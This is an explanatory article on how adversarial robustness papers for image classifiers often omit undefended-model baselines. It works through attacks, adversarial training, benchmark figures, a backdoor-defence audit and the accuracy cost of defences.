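# Selective reporting of defended-model results in adversarial robustness research

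## What a robustness paper reports and what it can leave out

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to give correct outputs on inputs deliberately altered to make it fail. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, traces attacks on spam filters to 2004 and credits two research groups with finding, in 2013, an effective way to attack neural networks. Many defences followed, and *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) puts the literature on the topic at more than 3,000 papers.

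A defended model has been trained or modified to resist adversarial inputs. An undefended model, also called "vanilla" or "standardly trained", has been trained in the ordinary way. Papers that propose a defence usually report the defended model's accuracy on ordinary inputs and under attack, but much less often report what an undefended model would score. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) finds this omission across almost the whole literature. Without that comparison, a reader cannot tell how much the defence reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs.

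### An adversarial example

The best-known case is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted each of its pixel values by .007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record after conversion to the scale used by GoogLeNet, an image classifier. GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%, though a person sees no difference between them. The radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks* reprints the picture with these results.

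Random noise of that size would rarely do this. Goodfellow and colleagues worked out, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, and then moved it by the full allowance in that direction:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's parameters, $J$ the error that training tries to reduce, and $\eta$ the change to the image. This is the fast gradient sign method, which needs a single step. They argue that it works because small changes add up. In a linear model whose weights have average size $m$, the change shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of input values. Even a 32×32 colour image has 3,072 input values.

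### What the attacker may do

A robustness figure is meaningful only for a specified attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides this specification, called the threat model, into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In most image research, the attacker's goal is to make the model give any wrong label. Researchers usually assume a "white-box" attacker, who knows the model completely, including its parameters. Security researchers have long held that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

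The perturbation budget limits how much an attacker can change an image. An image file stores each pixel as three channels (red, green and blue), each with a value from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every channel of every pixel by up to 8. Papers call this an $\ell_\infty$ budget because it caps the size of the largest single change but not the number of changes. Croce and colleagues use 8/255 for the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet, following thresholds that earlier researchers chose so that the correct label stays the same. Some limit is necessary because, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, an attacker who can move each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey, and no classifier could reliably label it.

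Those three datasets supply nearly all the numbers in this literature:

- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten categories, as *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) describes it, and each image is the 32×32 size given above.
- CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and Bunzel calls it the harder setting.
- ImageNet has over a million images in a thousand categories.

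Real attackers do not keep to pixel budgets, and Carlini and colleagues call the threat model that assumes they do "highly limited". They defend it by arguing that a model that fails against small pixel changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. Failing the test is therefore strong evidence of a problem, even though passing it is only weak evidence that a model is safe in use.

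### Adversarial training

Most defended image classifiers come from adversarial training, in which developers attack the training images while the model is learning and teach it the correct labels for the attacked versions. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a problem with two parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

The inner part searches the set $\Delta$ of permitted changes for the change $\delta$ that raises the error $L$ the most. The outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce that worst-case error. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack starts from a random point within the budget and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that increases the error, moving the result back inside the budget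 if it falls outside. For CIFAR-10, they took seven steps of size 2 for each batch of images, under a total budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale.

### Two accuracies, one of them a bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack, so it depends heavily on which attack is used.

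What a user of the model would like to know is the share of inputs on which it answers correctly for *every* permitted change. Croce and colleagues note that computing this true value is intractable in general. Evaluators run an attack instead. When the attack succeeds on an image, they hold a counterexample, and that image certainly does not count as robust. When it fails, a better attack may still succeed. Each improvement in the attack can only move images from the "survived" column to the "broken" one, so

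$$\text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy under any given attack.}$$

A defended model's accuracy can vary greatly with the attack used to test it. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images generated by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single-step attack. The network's accuracy was 95.1% against FGSM but 0.0% against seven steps of PGD with the same perturbation budget.

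Mathematical certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving that no permitted change to a given image can alter the model's answer. This bound is often far too low, but when developers train a model for certification, it can nearly meet the upper bound from attacks. RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues maintain, lists one such model, a small network with 32.24% provable robust accuracy and 32.64% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that serves as the standard test. The network's true robust accuracy lies between those figures, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

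### The four-cell table

Measuring two kinds of accuracy for both a defended and an undefended model gives four results. The RobustBench page for CIFAR-10 lists all four for one architecture, WideResNet-28-10, a network 28 layers deep and ten times wider than its basic design. The defended model comes from Wang, Pang and colleagues' 2023 paper *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, and the undefended model is in the last row of the leaderboard.

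| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| Defended model (Wang and colleagues) | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| Undefended model | 94.78% | 0.0% |

If an author prints only the first row, a reader learns that the defended model misclassifies about 7.6% of ordinary images and that an attacker can get wrong answers on at least 32.7% of test images, counting those the model already got wrong. The reader can also rank the model against other defended models tested with the same attack and budget.

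The defended model's row alone does not show how much the defence reduces clean accuracy. The accuracy gap measures this as the defended model's clean accuracy minus that of a chosen undefended model. Using the values in the first column, the gap is 92.44 − 94.78 = −2.34 percentage points. The 25-point drop within the row, from 92.44% to 67.31%, measures how much the attack reduces the defended model's accuracy.

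The 0.0% in the bottom right cell, the undefended model's accuracy under attack, is a check on the attack. Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to attack a similar undefended model and confirm that the attack succeeds. If the undefended model had kept, say, 40% accuracy under attack, much of the defended model's 67.31% might reflect a weak attack. Because the 0.0% is already the minimum, it is also the only robust accuracy figure in the table that a later attack cannot lower.

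With all four cells, a reader can work out how common attacks must be before the defended model makes fewer mistakes than the undefended one. Let $p$ be the share of inputs that an attacker has altered, and count every error as equally bad. The defended model then gets $92.44(1-p) + 67.31p$ per cent right and the undefended model $94.78(1-p)$ per cent. The two are equal at $p \approx 3.4\%$, and below that share the undefended model makes fewer mistakes. If a stronger attack lowers the 67.31%, the threshold rises. A reader cannot do this calculation from the first row alone, and it may be the one that matters most to a buyer. Carlini and colleagues observe that where attacks are improbable and their consequences mild, *any* loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable.

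The two rows also differ in training data. Wang and colleagues trained on 20 million additional synthetic images, and RobustBench records no such addition for the undefended model. The −2.34 points therefore combine the accuracy lost to adversarial training with any gained from the extra images. Mądry and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they trained the same wide network both ways. The defended version scored 87.3% clean and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD, while the undefended version scored 95.2% and 3.5%. The clean accuracy gap of −7.9 points raises the break-even share of attacked inputs to roughly 16%.

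### Where selection enters

Selective reporting here means publishing only some of the results needed to judge a defence, whether by convention or by choice. The term does not imply misconduct. Selection can occur in the comparison model, the attack, which version of the model goes into the table, and whether to publish at all.

An author who includes an undefended model still has to choose which one, and the choice changes the result. The undefended WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench scores 94.78%, but Bunzel uses 96.0% for the same architecture and 99.5% for the best undefended CIFAR-10 model of any design. Wang and colleagues' model scores 2.34 points below the first figure, 3.56 below the second and 7.06 below the third. All three gaps are correct, but they are useful for answering different questions.

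The choice of attack can matter even more. Mądry and colleagues tested their defended network against a range of attackers and reported every result. The network scored 86.0% on images made with seven steps of PGD against an undefended copy, 64.2% on images made against an independently trained defended copy, 50.0% when the seven steps targeted the network itself, and 45.8% when twenty steps did. A less careful author could have reported only one of these figures as the robust accuracy. Smaller settings also matter. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* used PGD with a step size of 0.007 and found it more effective than the 0.003 used in earlier papers, a detail most readers of a results table would overlook. NIST describes a history of defences that looked sound under relatively weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones.

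Researchers also choose which models to report, since one method can produce many that differ in network size, training data and random seed. The 2021 paper *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* has five entries on RobustBench, and their best known robust accuracy (the lowest that any recorded evaluation has found) ranges from 56.66% for a small network to 66.56% for a large one with extra data. An abstract that quoted only the top figure would be accurate but would mislead anyone planning to run the small network. Changing the seed usually shifts results less. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier five times, got a clean error of 0.77% in four runs and 0.83% in the other, and reported the average and the spread. Carlini and colleagues add that authors should release the exact model they evaluated, because outsiders who test a different version cannot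 check the published number.

A defence that nobody writes up does not appear in the literature or on any leaderboard. Croce and colleagues drew most of RobustBench's entries from papers at leading conferences. They also exclude some kinds of defence, including randomised classifiers, because standard attacks measure these poorly, and they acknowledge that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard. An average over its entries therefore covers only published, eligible defences and does not show how many others failed in the laboratory. Publication also does little to filter out weak defences. Two that appeared at major conferences in 2019 and 2020 score 0.28% and 0.26% on RobustBench.

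### Convention and concealment

An empty table cell doesn't show why the result is missing. Showing that authors omit a result by convention requires counting how many papers leave it out and checking whether reviewers or benchmark rules ever ask for it. A charge of deliberate concealment needs evidence that particular authors had the result before they published, that it was unfavourable, and that they dropped it for that reason. Relevant evidence would include an earlier draft that still contains the result, or evaluation logs whose output never reached the paper. Bunzel calls the missing comparison "not malicious", which is plausible for a habit so widespread, but his study compares accuracies and cannot establish anyone's motives.

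Plain error is another possibility, and with attacks it may be the usual one. Carlini and colleagues warn that researchers who have spent months on a defence easily take a failed attack as proof that the defence works, when the attack failed because they ran it incorrectly. Researchers who make this mistake are not hiding a lower number, because they never obtained one.

Sometimes a row missing from the main table appears elsewhere in the same paper. The main CIFAR-10 results table of Mądry and colleagues covers only the defended network. The undefended network's 95.2% accuracy appears in an earlier passage on network size, and all four cells are in the appendix.

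## Whether the undefended comparison is missing, and why

Bunzel writes that the gap between a defended model and its undefended counterpart is "rarely quantified", and that the undefended baseline is "almost always missing" from evaluations, but he gives no count of papers for either statement. He collected undefended accuracies from other sources for the 186 defended models on RobustBench, but does not report how many of the papers behind those models already contained such a figure. He also writes that RobustBench provides no undefended baselines, although its CIFAR-10 page has one in the last row. The claim that the baseline is almost always missing may well be right, but at present it rests on one specialist's knowledge of his field.

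### A small check

The table below uses three papers to show what the omission looks like in practice. One is the paper by Mądry and colleagues. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) proposed TRADES, a form of adversarial training with an adjustable weight on robustness. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) attacked existing models, both defended and undefended, and proposed no defence. MNIST, in the table, is a dataset of handwritten digits. Three papers are too few to show how common the omission is, and the two that propose defences are both from before 2020.

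| Paper | Dataset | Defended clean accuracy in the main results table | Undefended clean accuracy in the main results table | Undefended figure elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 87.3% | None | 95.2%, in a passage on network size |
| Mądry and colleagues | MNIST | 98.8% | None | 99.2%, in the description of the experiment |
| Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 84.92% and 88.64% (two settings) | None | 95.29%, in a passage on black-box attacks |
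| Zhang and colleagues | MNIST | 99.48% | None | 99.50%, in the same passage |
| Fenaux and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 87.72% (average of 66 models) | 94.02% (average of 12) | Not needed |
| Fenaux and colleagues | ImageNet | 71.66% (average of 17) | 75.78% (average of 68) | Not needed |

Both defence papers report the undefended accuracy, but it is hard to find. Zhang and colleagues mention the figure, 95.29%, only because they needed an undefended network from which to launch attacks on the defended ones. Their results table doesn't show that the more robust TRADES model's clean accuracy is 10.4 points lower. For six earlier defences, the table has a dash in place of the defended model's clean accuracy, so readers can't use it to work out the loss even if they know the undefended figure.

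The MNIST rows are the best evidence here against concealment. The defended network of Mądry and colleagues is only 0.4 points below the undefended one there, and the TRADES network is 0.02 points below. Authors who wanted to flatter their defence would have put those comparisons in the table. Both papers omit them, as they omit the less favourable comparisons on CIFAR-10, which is what one would expect if the omission were a habit.

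The abstracts of two papers and the conclusion of a third compare their results with other defences. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, report 64.20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and say that this beats most earlier work that used external data. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, report 70.69% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100, gains of 4.58 and 8.03 points over the previous best defences. Neither abstract gives a clean accuracy for any model. The conclusion of *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) likewise claims an improvement over adversarial training. These passages don't settle what the papers report in their tables.

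More information can disappear when surveys copy results. A table of defences in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) has a column for the error rate under attack but none for clean accuracy. For Mądry and colleagues, it lists 54.2%, the complement of their 45.8% robust accuracy. It omits their 87.3% clean accuracy, and has only one of the four cells a reader needs.

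To test Bunzel's claim on a full set of papers, such as those behind RobustBench's entries, a researcher would need to decide whether a number given only in the running text counts as reporting the comparison. Both defence papers above report it if such numbers count, but omit it otherwise.

### An audit of backdoor defences

Research on backdoors has been audited more closely. In a backdoor attack, an attacker poisons a model's training data so that the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a small patch, and then gives a label the attacker chose. A backdoor defence tries to remove this behaviour, often by training the model further on clean images. Researchers usually report the resulting loss of accuracy as the poisoned model's clean accuracy before the defence minus that after it. This comparison includes an undefended accuracy, but Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) argue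 in *TARE* that researchers leave out a different control.

Xu and colleagues read the six papers that introduced the defences and the rating in their study. For each paper, they recorded the change in clean accuracy from the main defence, whether the defence was ever applied to a never-poisoned model, and whether the paper stated or varied the amount of clean data available to the defender. Of the five papers that propose a defence, four reported losses between 0.2 and 3.6 points and one reported a gain of 0.86. The sixth paper is a benchmark covering nine defences. None of the six papers applied a defence to a never-poisoned model.

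The control they ask for is a "twin", trained with the same recipe, schedule and random seed but without the poison. The evaluator applies the same defence to it and measures the loss, which they call the tare, after the weight of an empty container:

$$\text{tare} = Q(\text{twin}) - Q(\text{twin after the defence})$$

Here $Q$ is clean accuracy. The twin has no backdoor to remove, so any accuracy it loses is damage that the defence does to a clean model. On one standard attack, the reported loss for a defence called SAU was 1.39 points, but the twin lost 2.70. For plain fine-tuning, the reported loss was 1.01 points, but the twin lost only 0.13. A reader who saw only the reported losses would conclude that the two defences do similarly little damage.

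The twin also shows when a defence's reported effect on accuracy depends on a badly trained starting model. For three of the sixteen attacks in BackdoorBench, the field's main benchmark in this audit, the configuration file first lowers the learning rate at epoch 100, when training ends. The rate therefore never falls, and the models finish with unusually low accuracy. Further training then raises it, so the defence appears to improve accuracy rather than reduce it. Xu and colleagues tested this by changing only the schedule. For WaNet, one of the three attacks, three defences raised the accuracy of never-poisoned twins by an average of 1.84 points under the original schedule and lowered it by 0.78 under a corrected one. When Xu and colleagues applied the faulty schedule to an attack that had a sound one, a loss of 0.50 points became a gain of 2.08.

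The benchmark's scoring rule hides the problem. It combines the fall in attack success, $\Delta A$, with the fall in clean accuracy, $\Delta Q$:

$$\text{rating} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\max(0, \Delta A) - \max(0, \Delta Q) + 1\right]$$

A gain in accuracy makes $\Delta Q$ negative, and the second maximum then sets it to zero. This happened in 13 of 15 leaderboard cells for the undertrained models and in none of 25 for healthy ones. An implausible gain might have prompted someone to check the training schedule, but the rating records it as zero accuracy loss, even though no author chose to suppress it.

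Xu and colleagues read in full 48 papers proposing backdoor defences and found two whose claims of defence without loss of performance depended on the undertrained models. One of the two reported a 3.4% improvement on WaNet. When Xu and colleagues ran its code on a matching model that had never been poisoned, that model gained 2.43 points with the faulty schedule and lost 0.41 with the corrected one. Only one person classified the papers, so the count of two is provisional. Xu and colleagues also credit earlier researchers with running defences on clean models, so the control was known and available.

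For adversarial training, the corresponding control is an undefended model with the same architecture and training data. A well-known accuracy figure from someone else's model is better than no control, but the comparison then also reflects differences in training recipe.

### Bunzel's three reasons

Bunzel offers three explanations for the omission but tests none of them. The first, which has the most support, is that authors write for other robustness researchers, whose implicit baseline is the previous best defence. The abstracts above fit this explanation, and so does the exception in the table. Fenaux and colleagues studied how attacks transfer between defended and undefended models, so they needed results for both and reported both. Whether authors report the undefended result seems to depend on their research question.

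The second reason is that defences often use architectures that are uncommon on ordinary accuracy leaderboards, which makes a published match hard to find. Bunzel found an exact architectural match for 90 defended models and had to use a related architecture for another 94. This is a difficulty for outsiders, but researchers who develop a defence already have the network and the data and can train an undefended copy, as the teams behind both defence papers in the check did. According to Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training is more than ten times slower than ordinary training, so the copy would typically add less than a tenth to the computing time. With newer, faster versions of adversarial training, the total time would be shorter and the copy would take up a larger share of it.

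Bunzel's third reason is extra training data. If the defended model learned from additional images, it is fair to ask whether the undefended one should have them too. But he finds that only 26.5% of the defended models in the main CIFAR-10 category, 23.7% in CIFAR-100 and one of 30 on ImageNet used extra data, so this can't explain an omission for the rest. Researchers who did use extra data could train both models on it, or report the undefended model with and without it.

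### Incentives from peer review

Publication incentives might explain why the habit persists. Reviewers readily recognise the value of beating the previous best defence, but they could object to a row showing ten points of lost accuracy. This explanation is plausible but conjectural. Authors like to lead with a record, so the abstracts above would look the same even if nobody worried about reviewers. Some conferences publish their reviews, so a researcher could check whether papers that include an undefended baseline fare worse.

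There is better evidence that researchers get little credit for checking other people's defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) observes that academics typically do not regard breaking a single defence as a research contribution. The attack papers it cites each broke between eight and thirteen. A researcher who finds a fault in one defence therefore has a reason to wait until they have found enough others for a paper, and in the meantime the published figure goes uncorrected. The observation comes from people who have written many of those papers, but they make it in passing and do not measure it.

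Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Position* that peer review across machine learning lets through misleading and incorrect work, and that conferences have no robust process for correcting it. They propose a "Refutations and Critiques" track as a reputable place for such corrections, and include an example submission about a paper selected for an oral presentation at a leading 2025 conference.

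A track for publishing refutations would suit a defence whose reported robust accuracy turned out to be wrong. It would help less with a missing undefended baseline, because a paper that omits one may contain no false statement to refute. Critics could still use the track to publish a survey of reporting practice, but editors and reviewers can deal with a missing baseline more easily by asking for it before publication.

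Researchers have an obvious incentive to leave failed defences unpublished, but its effect on robustness research is unknown. Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty published defences that later analysis found ineffective, but these are a different kind of failure because their authors thought the defences worked.

### Can a reader fill the gap?

An omitted comparison matters less if anyone can produce it by running the paper's code. Carlini and colleagues provide some evidence on this from a study of whether language models could break defences automatically. To collect defences, they began with almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to the preprint server arXiv over ten years. A simple classifier cut these to just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, and GPT-4o cut those to 1,652 that might propose defences. Manual selection left 211. The team tried to run each one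 and succeeded with 46.

The fall from 1,652 papers to 211 mostly reflects how the researchers selected them. They had set GPT-4o to include doubtful cases, so some of the 1,652 were not defence papers. They dropped papers that did not link to code. They also wanted variety, so they kept only one or a few of the dozens of variants of adversarial training, because an attack on one would probably work on the rest. The ratio of 211 to 1,652 is therefore not the share of defence papers with usable code.

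The number of papers fell from 211 to 46 because Carlini and colleagues could not reproduce the rest. All 211 papers had code, but the code for about 78% of them did not run after a few hours of work, usually because software libraries were outdated or instructions for installing the software or training the model were missing. Carlini and colleagues stress that they are not accusing these papers of error. Their standard for reproducing a paper was also low, since the implementation had to work but did not have to match the published accuracy. They might have reproduced more papers with more time, and because they preferred variety, the 211 are not representative of adversarial training in particular.

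Even so, the result weakens the argument that readers can work out the comparison themselves. To train an undefended model under the same conditions, they would need a working training script, and for most of these papers a skilled team could not get one running in an afternoon. The original researchers could get the undefended result with one extra run on a system they have already set up.

### The case for leaving it out

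Researchers who omit the undefended model have a respectable argument. It has almost no robust accuracy, so nobody who needs robustness would choose it. The undefended MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues fell from 99.2% to 6.4% accuracy under a single-step attack, while the defended network scored 95.6%. The results table of Zhang and colleagues shows what a row for an undefended model would look like. Two earlier regularisation methods in it had the highest clean accuracies of the CIFAR-10 models, at 94.64% and 95.34%, but scored 0.15% and 0% under attack.

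A paper that proposes a defence is usually asking whether it beats other defences. For this purpose the undefended figure drops out of the arithmetic. If two defended models have clean accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, and $r$ is the accuracy of the same undefended reference, then

$$(a_1 - r) - (a_2 - r) = a_1 - a_2.$$

Subtracting the undefended reference score changes every defended score by the same amount, so it cannot change their order. Xu and colleagues accept that their own control, which corrects the starting point, does not change the ranking within a single attack, because all the defences start from the same poisoned model. Specialists also know roughly what an undefended CIFAR-10 network scores, and any choice of reference is open to dispute.

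The argument works for a ranking of defences built on one architecture with one training set, but it fails if either differs, because $r$ then differs too. Bunzel uses undefended accuracies of 93.02% for a ResNet-18, a smaller network, and 96.0% for a WideResNet-28-10. If defended versions of both scored 88%, they would tie on clean accuracy, but one defence would have lowered it by 5 points and the other by 8. A results table without the undefended accuracies would hide this difference, which bears directly on which method is better.

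Authors also make claims that go beyond ranking. Zhang and colleagues write that, over a range of settings, TRADES can produce classifiers with "both high robustness and high accuracy". When they tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 within this range, its clean accuracy ran from 87.01% down to 81.72%. Whether that is high depends on how accurate the network would be without the defense. The defended models make roughly 1.9 to 2.6 times as many errors on ordinary images as Bunzel's model, which reached 93.02% with a different training recipe.

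Other readers have not yet decided whether to use a defence at all. Bunzel gives the example of a paper that reports 84% clean accuracy. A company can't tell from that number whether it would be giving up 2 points of accuracy, which it might accept in exchange for protection, or 10, which might make the product unusable. The undefended model is a serious option for this company, since it is probably what the company runs today.

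The case for omission justifies only leaving the undefended model out of the ranking. The table can still report its result in a row marked as a reference.

### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Another possible reason for silence is security, since telling people that a model is defended might help them attack it. Fenaux and colleagues studied this for transfer attacks, in which the attacker cannot see or query the target and crafts the altered image on a substitute model, called a surrogate. They used nine attacks and 181 models. Attacks generally worked better when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended, so an attacker gains by knowing whether the target is defended.

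To price that knowledge they treated the situation as a game. Each side chooses a defended or an undefended model, and the attacker's score is the share of images that the target gets wrong. For one attack, VNI-FGSM, on ImageNet, the scores were:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A defender who announces the choice of model in advance does best to pick a defended one. The attacker then uses a defended surrogate and scores 36.41%. A defender who keeps the choice secret can do better by choosing at random, with a 21.53% chance of using an undefended model. Defended and undefended surrogates then give the attacker the same expected score of 36.07%, which is 0.34 points lower than when the choice is announced.

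Across nine attacks on two datasets, disclosure made the defender worse off in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When Fenaux and colleagues let the attacker choose the best of the nine attacks, the loss from disclosure was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. These losses depend on the restrictive assumption that an open defender must commit to one kind of model. Because one side's gain is the other's loss in this game, a defender could announce the 21.53% policy, keep only each random draw secret, and lose nothing.

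Research on transfer attacks was missing a comparison because earlier evaluations had used only undefended surrogates. This made defended models look safer than they were. In the same experiments, the best attack from an undefended surrogate added 4.61 points to the error rate of defended CIFAR-10 models, while the best attack from a defended surrogate added 17.19, or 3.73 times as much.

None of this is a reason to omit the undefended accuracy from a defence paper. The finding concerns an operator who hides what a deployed system is running. A paper that proposes a defence has already disclosed that its model is defended, and an attacker cannot use the clean accuracy of an undefended copy to work out which of the two a company has deployed.

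## Calculating the accuracy cost of a defence

To calculate what a defence cost, a reader needs the defended model's clean accuracy and one other number. If the defended model $m$ has clean accuracy $a_m$ and the reference model has clean accuracy $r$, the accuracy gap is

$$\Delta_{\text{clean}}(m, r) = a_m - r.$$

A negative gap means that the defended model classifies fewer ordinary images correctly than the reference model. Bunzel defines the gap this way in VanillaBench and reports robust accuracy separately, because a combined score would hide how a model does on each measure. The main difficulty is choosing $r$.

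### Choosing a reference model

Five kinds of reference model are in use or easy to construct, and each answers a different question.

- An undefended copy with the same architecture, training recipe and data shows how much accuracy the defence itself removed, since nothing else differs.
- A published accuracy for the same architecture gives an estimate of that loss without any training. The estimate also absorbs every difference in recipe and data between the two teams.
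- The best undefended model of the year shows how much accuracy a developer gave up at the time by choosing the defended model over the most accurate one available.
- The median model on a leaderboard shows how the defended model compares with a middling published classifier. What counts as middling depends on who submitted results.
- The best undefended model ever published shows how far the defended model falls short of the highest accuracy anyone has reached, whatever the size of the network or the amount of training data.

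A company that wants to replace a classifier should use its current model's accuracy on the company's own images as the reference.

Comparing a defended model with an undefended copy of the same model is the only way to isolate the defence's effect on accuracy. A defended ResNet-18 is less accurate than the best published model partly because of its architecture, and an undefended ResNet-18 would also be less accurate.

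### One defended model, six gaps

Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-28-10 correctly classifies 92.44% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy can be compared with that of any of four undefended models with the same architecture. One is listed in the last row of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 page. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) trained another when they introduced the architecture in *Wide Residual Networks*.

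The remaining two come from *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020), which proposes a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training. The lowest accuracy it reports for this architecture comes from an ordinary optimiser and basic augmentation (random alterations to the training images). The highest comes from the new optimiser, stronger augmentation and 1,800 passes through the training data. Bunzel took the median and best accuracies in the table from Papers with Code, a website that ranks published results.

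| Reference for the 92.44% model | Clean accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, RobustBench | 94.78% | −2.34 |
| WideResNet-28-10, Zagoruyko and Komodakis | 96.0% | −3.56 |
| WideResNet-28-10, basic recipe from 2020 | 96.5% | −4.06 |
| WideResNet-28-10, strongest recipe from 2020 | 98.4% | −5.96 |
| Median model on Papers with Code | 98.90% | −6.46 |
| Best model by 2023, also the best ever | 99.50% | −7.06 |

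The four undefended WideResNet-28-10 models differ in accuracy by up to 3.6 points, which is more than the whole gap in the top row. An author who wanted a small gap could therefore choose a poorly trained reference and still accurately describe the comparison as "same architecture". A reader should ask where the reference accuracy came from and how the reference model was trained. RobustBench lists no paper for its undefended model.

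Chance affects the gap much less. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy of 94% has a standard error of about 0.24 points. If two models made unrelated mistakes, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 0.35 points at these accuracies. Models tested on the same images tend to make many of the same mistakes, which lowers that figure. A gap of −2.34 points is therefore much larger than chance is likely to produce, but a gap of a few tenths of a point is weak evidence of a real difference.

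A difference in percentage points also doesn't show the relative increase in errors. The defended model misclassifies 7.56% of images, which is 1.4 times the error rate of RobustBench's undefended model, 1.9 times that of the original WideResNet-28-10 and about 15 times that of the best model.

### VanillaBench's method and results

Bunzel repeated this calculation for 186 models on four RobustBench tracks, each of which combines a dataset with a perturbation budget. Three tracks, one for each dataset, use the $\ell_\infty$ budgets described earlier. The fourth uses CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, which limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. This budget allows much less overall change than the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, under which an attacker who altered every channel of every pixel by the full amount would make a change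 of $\ell_2$ length 1.74.

He used the Papers with Code leaderboards for the best, median and best-of-the-year references. He also calculated the median of the ten most accurate models, and recalculated the aggregate statistics without entries marked as using extra training data. For matched architectures on ImageNet, he used torchvision, a public library of pretrained models, and chose its original weights over later ones trained with an improved recipe. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, he used two public code projects and the papers that introduced the architectures. Where he found no accuracy for the exact architecture, he substituted a related architecture, which he calls a proxy.

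The table gives his mean gaps in percentage points, with the number of exact architecture matches in brackets.

| Track | Models | Best ever | Median | Best of the year | Matched architecture | Exact matches only | Ten most robust, against best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 98 | −12.01 | −11.41 | −11.92 | −7.59 | −7.92 (41) | −5.85 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 20 | −7.71 | −7.11 | −7.70 | −3.50 | −4.04 (9) | −5.70 |
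| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 38 | −29.47 | −24.34 | −29.40 | −17.47 | −13.96 (10) | −21.21 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 30 | −17.88 | −9.48 | −17.76 | −8.52 | −8.52 (30) | −13.06 |

When every model on a track has the same reference, the mean gap is the mean clean accuracy minus that reference. The defended models on the main CIFAR-10 track average 87.49%, so with a reference of 99.50% the mean gap is 87.49 − 99.50 = −12.01 points. The best-ever and median columns therefore add no information about individual defences beyond their average clean accuracy, whereas the matched columns do, because $r$ changes with the architecture.

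The best-of-the-year column hardly differs from the best-ever column because the highest accuracies were reached years ago. By Bunzel's count, undefended models reached 99.37% on CIFAR-10 by 2019 and 99.50% by 2020, and nobody has improved on 99.50% since. A defence published in 2023 is therefore compared with the same accuracy under either rule.

On ImageNet, the gap nearly doubles when it is measured from the best model instead of the median. The ImageNet leaderboard has 105 entries with accuracies from 38.1% to 91.0%, and the lowest come from models given only one or a few examples of each class. These entries pull the median down, although nobody would deploy such models as general classifiers. The CIFAR leaderboards have only 20 to 22 entries each, so adding or removing a few could move their medians.

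Leaderboard averages also include some unusual defences. The certified network with 44.73% clean accuracy has a gap of −54.77 points against the best model, and excluding it would change the CIFAR-10 mean from −12.01 to −11.57. The smallest gap among exact matches on that track is −2.18 points. This is consistent with a ResNet-18 that has 90.84% clean accuracy but almost no robustness, with a robust accuracy of 1.35% on RobustBench.

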